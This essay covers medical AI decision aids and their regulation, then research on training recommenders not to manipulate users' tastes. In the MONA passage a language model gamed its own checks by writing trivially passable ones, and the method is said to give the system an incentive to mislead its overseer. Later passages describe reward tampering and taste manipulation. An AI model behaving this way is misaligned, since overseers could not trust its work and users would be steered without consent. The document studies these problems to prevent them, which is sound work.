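Reviewers do not always follow an insurer's software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on medical AI, describes records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not, even though the companies earn part of their pay from savings on denials. This may overstate how often the reviewers disagreed with the AI, since it may have been meant only to approve the easy requests and leave the rest to people, without recommending refusal.

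### Prompting a conversation

Prompts can also influence doctors openly and for the patient's benefit. Many people with advanced cancer never discuss with their doctor what they would want if they became very ill. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians on Serious Illness Conversations Among Patients With Cancer* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) tested a way to encourage these conversations at nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within six months. Each week, clinicians received an email that compared the number of these conversations they had held with the numbers for their colleagues, and listed up to six upcoming patients with a predicted risk of at least 10%. Clinicians also received a text message on the day of the appointment unless they had opted out.

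The clinics started using the system in random order, so the researchers could compare clinics that had it with clinics still waiting. The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. Among high-risk patients, clinicians recorded a conversation at 15.2% of visits with the system and 3.6% without it. In a longer follow-up published in 2023, the team found that 7.5% of the patients who died had received chemotherapy or similar drugs near the end of life with the system, compared with 10.4% without it. Hospice use, deaths in hospital and intensive care near the end of life did not change.

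The trial can't show how much the predictions contributed, because clinicians received the model's list, the comparison with colleagues and the text messages together. A reminder about every patient with advanced cancer might have done nearly as well. The main result also counts documented conversations, which could have been brief or clumsy.

Like Practice Fusion's prompts, those in the cancer clinics interrupted busy clinicians about a particular patient and relied on people's tendency to do what is in front of them. But clinicians knew the purpose of the cancer clinics' prompts and could assess it, and the prompts were meant to lead to a conversation rather than a prescription. That also makes the model's errors less harmful. A patient whom the model wrongly lists may have an uncomfortable talk earlier than necessary, but unlike in the examples of self-fulfilling predictions, nobody withdraws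 treatment because of the score.

### One radiologist or two

The largest randomised evidence on an AI decision aid comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports the trial's full results. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, so the software influenced where radiologists looked and how many of them read each mammogram. In interim results, this cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

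| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening correctly cleared the same share of healthy women in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings matter because they include those that radiologists missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. The trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse than the usual method.

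The sensitivity figures do not clearly show that AI-supported screening was better. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers found at screening or before the next one, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next round. Finding them early may save lives if they are dangerous and slow to appear, but some might never have harmed the woman.

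Radiologists in the trial may well have missed some cancers because the software did not mark them, as happened in Taib's experiment, but any such misses did not outweigh the cancers the software helped them find.

### Colonoscopy without the software

A trial of this kind can miss harm that appears only when doctors work without the software. Doctors use colonoscopies to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and some use AI that highlights possible adenomas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined whether regular use of such a system made doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. All 19 doctors were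 experienced.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance. Doctors who grow used to a system that points out growths may search less actively without it, much as the students in Vicente and Matute's experiments kept making an AI's errors after its advice had stopped.

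But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. In the second period the doctors also did 734 examinations with AI, for a total of 1,382, nearly three quarters more than before. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas even if their skills were unchanged. The patients may also have differed, although the researchers adjusted for measured differences such as age and sex. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. If the software helped at all, this suggests that something besides lost skill, such as workload or a healthier group of patients, lowered the rate.

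Even if the AI caused the fall, three months of data can't show whether the doctors had lost an ability or had only formed a habit that a reminder would break. A better test would be to give the system to randomly chosen doctors for several months, then have all the doctors work without it. The answer matters most to patients where AI is available only some of the time, because a centre that always uses it seldom depends on what its doctors can do alone.

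### American rules on decision aids

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but Congress exempted some decision aids in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets the exemption. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, but other software can if it supports a health professional's decisions and lets that person independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them.

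On 6 January 2026, the FDA loosened its interpretation of the exemption for clinical decision support software without first asking for public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). It had previously expected exempt software to offer more than one option. It now intends not to regulate software that gives a single recommendation when only one is "clinically appropriate", but Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define that phrase. Use in urgent decisions no longer disqualifies a product under the same criterion, according to the National Law Review, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) adds that the FDA has dropped its strict bar on risk scores. These changes could help a tool such as a sepsis alert qualify for the exemption, provided that clinicians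 can review the basis for its recommendations.

The experiments described earlier give little support for the old rule about multiple options, since physicians treating sepsis did no better with a list than with a single recommendation. The experiments also raise doubts about the exemption's main safeguard, because a biased model misled clinicians even when they could see which parts of an X-ray it relied on.

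Since January 2025, separate rules have required developers who include a predictive tool in federally certified records software to give users 31 pieces of information, including who built the tool, who paid for it, what data it learned from and how well it performs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which runs the certification program, abolished this requirement in October 2026. The change takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the change also ends developers' duty to manage the tools' risks as a condition of certification.

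The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures and that compliance costs discouraged investment. Nonalgorithmic accepts the first point but argues that the disclosures mattered mainly to the hospital committees that choose and monitor these tools. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed it. A hospital that wants the information will now have to make it a condition of purchase, which is easier for a large hospital system than for a small clinic using free software.

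The 31 disclosures would not have applied to the pain alert because it was not a predictive tool, but the vendor would have had to name the sponsor of a machine-learning version. Disclosure would have helped only if the vendor told the truth, and the government alleged that Practice Fusion had deceived its certifier under the same program. Kickbacks remain a crime regardless of disclosure rules, but investigators may find them harder to detect if nobody has to state who paid.

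## Methods for removing the incentive to influence users

Disclosure rules can reveal who paid for a system's influence, but they don't change what its training rewards. Researchers have proposed several ways to train recommenders so that changing users earns no reward. Recommenders trained this way may still change users as a side effect. This work barely covers clinical models, since a model trained once on old records gets no reward for swaying clinicians.

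### Keeping the system short-sighted

The simplest method is to train a recommender only on the immediate result of each recommendation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why this removes some incentives to influence users and leaves others. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. The system's reward is -100 for the first such video and +100 for each later one, so converting Bob gives a positive total only if the system counts at least three steps.

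Clickbait has the opposite pattern, because it gets a click now but loses the platform some of the user's trust later. A myopic system will always show it, while one with a longer horizon can learn to stop. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. No single horizon removes both incentives, because a short one leaves out the later loss of trust and a long one rewards converting Bob.

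Selection between versions of a system can undo training meant to make it short-sighted, as happened when Krueger and colleagues repeatedly copied their best learners. They also tried a different outer procedure that adjusted the learners to maximise total reward over an interval. This brought back far-sighted behaviour only when the interval was longer than one step, whereas copying could do so even with a single step. A company that wanted a truly short-sighted recommender would therefore have to stop using user retention to choose between versions, and even that might not be enough. It would also lose its best evidence that a ranker that promoted clickbait was driving people away.

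Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose short-sighted training in which the reward for each action is its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. For example, an editor might give extra points to a first Spanish lesson because she expects it to serve the user well. The system would learn to recommend the lesson without being trained on what the user did afterwards.

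They tested this method on language models and simple grid worlds, not recommenders. In one test, a model first wrote checks for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write checks that were trivial to pass, but the new method did not. Such tricks could return, however, when the overseer's approval depended on observed outcomes. That dependence would be hard to avoid on a platform like the short-video app described earlier, whose engineers weighted likes and comments by how they related to later use. The method also doesn't prevent manipulation that is rewarded within a single step, and it gives the system an incentive to mislead the overseer.

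### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' own remedy is to move learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from a change it has caused. Each copy holds one learner, and after every step each learner moves to the next copy. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

The prisoner's dilemma from their tests shows why this works. Cooperating costs a learner 0.5 now and adds 1 to the next reward in the same copy. Suppose one learner always cooperates and another always defects:

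| | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Each stays in its own copy | 0 | −0.5 |
| They swap copies every round | −1 | 0.5 |

Without swapping, selection favours the cooperator because it benefits from its own earlier moves. Swapping gives that benefit to the defector instead, so selection favours the myopic behaviour that the designers wanted.

In both simple tests, swapping reduced unwanted behaviour to about the level of learners that had never gone through selection. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. But Krueger and colleagues found that swapping was not effective in the simulated news site.

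*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* offers an explanation based on a rerun of the same simulation. Swapping slowed learning at first, so readers' interests changed less. It also stopped the learners from fitting too closely to one set of readers, which eventually made them more accurate. More accurate recommenders change readers' interests faster in this simulation, so the interests ended up changing more. Swapping also only weakens the incentive, because learners return to each copy after a full rotation.

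On a real platform, the copies would have to be separate groups of users, and rankers would rotate between them. Krueger and colleagues assume that the copies don't affect one another, but users in different groups share posts and talk to each other. By design, rotation would also prevent a company from measuring which ranker keeps users longest, and few companies would welcome that.

### Scoring a choice as if it had changed nobody

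Path-specific objectives remove the incentive to influence users from the reward calculation. The method divides the state of the world into "delicate" and "robust" parts. The delicate parts, such as a person's political views, are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. The robust parts are everything else, such as what a user clicks on.

A small diagram of a recommender has two routes from a recommendation to the reward:

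recommendation → click → reward

recommendation → tastes → later click → reward

To rule out the second route, the designers cut the arrows that lead into the user's tastes, and fill in the tastes that she would have had under some default course of action. They then compute the reward of each possible recommendation with those tastes in place. If a is the recommendation, ā the default and Z the user's tastes, the system maximises

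U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a).

In the earlier ten-step example, a far-sighted system picks topic B over topic A because showing B leads the user to like it. If the designers make the system calculate clicks as though her tastes stayed at their starting point, ten showings of B are worth only 4 clicks against 5 for A, so the system picks A and has no incentive to change her tastes. It has no incentive to preserve them either, because if a friend gets her interested in B, the next calculation starts from her new tastes and the system will show her B.

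The designers can fill in the user's tastes in three ways:

| Baseline | Tastes used to compute the reward | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | Her tastes at the time of the decision | Tastes change little |
| State baseline | Tastes predicted by a rule for how they normally change | Designers know how tastes usually develop |
| Policy baseline | Tastes she would develop under another, trusted recommender | Designers can simulate the whole system |

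*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* tested all three in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as robust. Across 100 runs, all three reduced the change in interests by similar amounts, and the policy baseline reduced it slightly more than the others. Accuracy fell very little, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

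The interests still changed, even with random recommendations, because the simulation makes readers keener on whatever they see. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that a system which isn't trying to change it is unlikely to do harm. The paper suggests that political views might be fairly stable, since people hear many competing influences. It adds that they wouldn't be if the content that interests a person most today also happens to radicalise her. Removing the incentive would not help in that case.

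Beyond a single step, no experiment on users can measure the quantity that the system is meant to maximise, because it combines the clicks that follow a recommendation with the tastes the user would have had without it. No user can be observed in both situations. Designers can compute the quantity in a simulation, but its accuracy then depends on how realistic the simulated user is.

### Why fixes for reward tampering do not carry over

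Reward tampering occurs when a system interferes with how its reward is calculated. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for it cannot protect a recommender's users, even though a user's reaction determines the recommender's reward.

Standard models of reward tampering include hidden parameters that represent what the designers really want. The system cannot change the correct values of these parameters. It can only distort its own estimate of them, and the remedies ensure that it gains nothing by doing so. Recommendations, however, can change a user's tastes themselves, so there is no fixed value for these remedies to protect.

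Three of the four remedies that Kasirzadeh and Evans consider also need an assumption called "uninformativity", which means that the hidden parameters have no direct effect on what the system observes next. Users' tastes violate this assumption because they affect clicks, which the system observes. Engineers could satisfy the assumption by hiding all clicks from the system, but then the system could not learn which recommendations succeed.

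This argument is convincing against those three remedies, but it doesn't rule out path-specific objectives. This method removes the causal diagram's arrows into the user's tastes but keeps the arrow from tastes to clicks, so the system can still learn from what people do. However, it requires designers to simulate the user.

The fourth remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a frozen model of the user predicts, as Everitt and colleagues suggested. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this could work in principle. But a person who becomes interested in politics on her own would get poor recommendations from a system that still used last year's model of her. Developers could update the model regularly, but to keep out changes the recommender caused, they would need to know how her tastes would have developed without it.

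### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues (2022) try to estimate how a new recommender would change users' tastes before it is deployed. They train a neural network on old logs to model how users' tastes respond to what they see, then use it to predict the changes under the new recommender. They compare this prediction with a set of changes they are willing to treat as safe, and penalise the recommender for the difference.

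Let u_t be a user's tastes at step t, and let r_t(u) be how well the item she picks matches tastes u. The distance from a safe path of tastes is

D = Σ E[r_t(u_t) − r_t(u_t^safe)], summed over all steps.

The distance is large when users like what they pick only because their tastes have moved. The paper uses two safe paths: the user's original tastes, and the tastes she would have developed with a random feed. Subtracting a third of each distance from engagement gives

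⅓ [r_t(u_t) + r_t(u_0) + r_t(u_t^random)],

so the penalised recommender in effect maximises the average of three scores. These are the results for the simulated users on a circle described earlier:

| How the items score, over ten steps | Myopic | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| By users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By users' original tastes | 1.99 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
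| By the tastes a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total, as published | 9.69 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The ordinary myopic recommender scored 40% worse than the penalised reinforcement learner. The penalised system's better score is unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to maximise the same total they used to judge it. They also trained it on the learned model of users instead of the true rules, which is a more useful test. It still scored 15.52 on the true rules, so errors in the model lowered its score only slightly.

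Carroll and colleagues describe the penalised system's loss of engagement as slight. The loss was 8% relative to the myopic recommender, but 30% relative to the unpenalised reinforcement learner, which scored 7.49. The penalised system also chose items that suited users' original tastes better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28). Users who were happy with how their tastes had changed might find its recommendations stale.

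### What counts as natural

The penalty depends on which changes the designers call safe. In the 2022 paper, natural change ideally means the way a person's tastes would develop if she could see and consider everything available. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers use a random feed instead.

A random feed also changes people's tastes, as it did in the simulation. On a real platform, its effects would depend on the catalogue. If most videos about a war took one side, a random feed would show mostly that side, and the penalty would treat any resulting change of opinion as safe.

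On X, the chronological feed also carried the algorithm's earlier influence, through the accounts that people had started following, so it was less neutral than it might seem. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limiting how far people's preferences may move from what they would be under a baseline, and accept that the right baseline depends on the context.

Even a perfect estimate of how a user would have changed without the system can be a poor baseline, because natural change can be bad. Suppose a teenager's friends are drawing her into extreme dieting, and a feed with good cooking videos would draw her out. The natural baseline treats the dieting as safe and penalises the feed for interfering. Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the general point that using such a baseline means giving up on helping people do better than they would have alone.

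### Which version of a person to serve

The 2024 paper asks what a system should maximise when it can change the standard by which people judge it. It represents a person's tastes, beliefs and mood by a variable θ, which determines how she rates each action and which those actions can alter. It then compares eight possible objectives:

| Whose ratings count | Main trouble |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment, as in most reinforcement learning recommenders | Rewards making her easier to please |
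| The person at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can lock her into her first opinions |
| The person she would have become without the system | Cannot help her do better than that, and may still reward some influence |
| The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how she changes | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The person at the next step only | Allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
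| A version of her that the designers consider right | Designers have to decide who she should be |
| Every version of her that could result | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last objective requires that every possible version of the person rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as having no system. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this requirement, since the version of Bob who distrusts conspiracy theories would reject any exposure to them.

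Starting preferences can be a poor guide even when nobody has manipulated them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that helped him pursue this ambition would make him miserable, but if it instead followed the preferences he would have as a poet, it would never encourage him to try.

Carroll and colleagues assumed complete knowledge of how people rate things and how those ratings change, so better data would not remove these conflicts. However, their examples are tiny, and a single bad case shows only that an objective can fail. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

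### Asking users

Designers would have less to decide if users could say which changes to their preferences they wanted. Ashton and Franklin argue that without this information, no causal diagram or penalty can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They want recommenders to learn "meta-preferences", meaning preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone may wish she didn't enjoy a film, or wish she liked mushrooms. A system that protected her present tastes would never help her learn to like mushrooms.

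One proposal is for a recommender to predict how an item would change a user and ask for her consent before showing it. Film classification is a rough precedent, since it warns people about a film's content before they watch. A recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If it had inferred a taste for 1970s musicals from a few evenings' viewing, the user could say whether she likes them in general or those evenings were an exception.

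Asking users seems necessary because clicks don't reveal whether people approve of their own habits. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) makes this argument using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. A person who is trying to spend less time on her phone may click as often as one who is happy with her habits. Brown recommends systems that users can control and that explain their suggestions, since an unexplained recommendation may lead people to draw false conclusions about themselves.

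Ashton and Franklin did not test their proposal. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) provides some related evidence from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Members predicted their own ratings better than the site's recommender did, though the most certain members were somewhat overoptimistic. Most members ignored the request for a prediction. It is also easier for people to know that they will enjoy a film than to know whether they would welcome a change in their outlook after six months of similar films.

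Consent would be even harder to obtain on a feed that delivers 400 videos a day. The platform would have to ask about broad directions, such as more politics or less dieting, and predict which videos would lead users in those directions. Asking can also influence people. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form preferences while answering, and that the wording and order of questions affect what they say. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might learn to change users' meta-preferences and so obtain consent for whatever it did. They expect meta-preferences to be harder to change than ordinary tastes because they are more stable, but nobody knows how much harder.

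Users can also protect themselves by ignoring some recommendations, but in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, the simulated users who do so eventually stop clicking altogether.

### Tests on live platforms

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test on a live platform of any of these methods as a way to remove the incentive to influence users. YouTube compared a short-sighted ranker with a longer-sighted one, but its aim was to increase engagement, not to protect users' tastes. The experiments that moved hostile posts down people's feeds changed what people saw but did not change what the platforms' own rankers were trained to maximise.

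The closest live tests concern bias in feedback loops. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy over repeated retraining, in simulation or on live users. Most of the 24 had an author from industry, so companies are willing to run and publish such work. But more than half, including most of the live tests, measured only performance, such as click-through rate. The review also focused on loops in which a model retrains on its own selections, rather than loops in which users change.

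A live test would need careful design because the recommender would keep learning during the test, as it did during the bedtime-reminder campaign. Luo and colleagues suggest that companies could deliberately use interventions like those reminders to discover tastes the recommender has missed. A platform that tested a penalty on some users would have to keep their data out of its ordinary training data and follow users with and without the penalty long after the trial ended.

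The loss of engagement may discourage companies more than the design of these methods. Engagement fell by 30% in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, while TikTok's leadership would reportedly accept only a 5% loss of viewing time from its screen-time tools. The loss on a real platform could be much smaller, but only the platforms can measure it.
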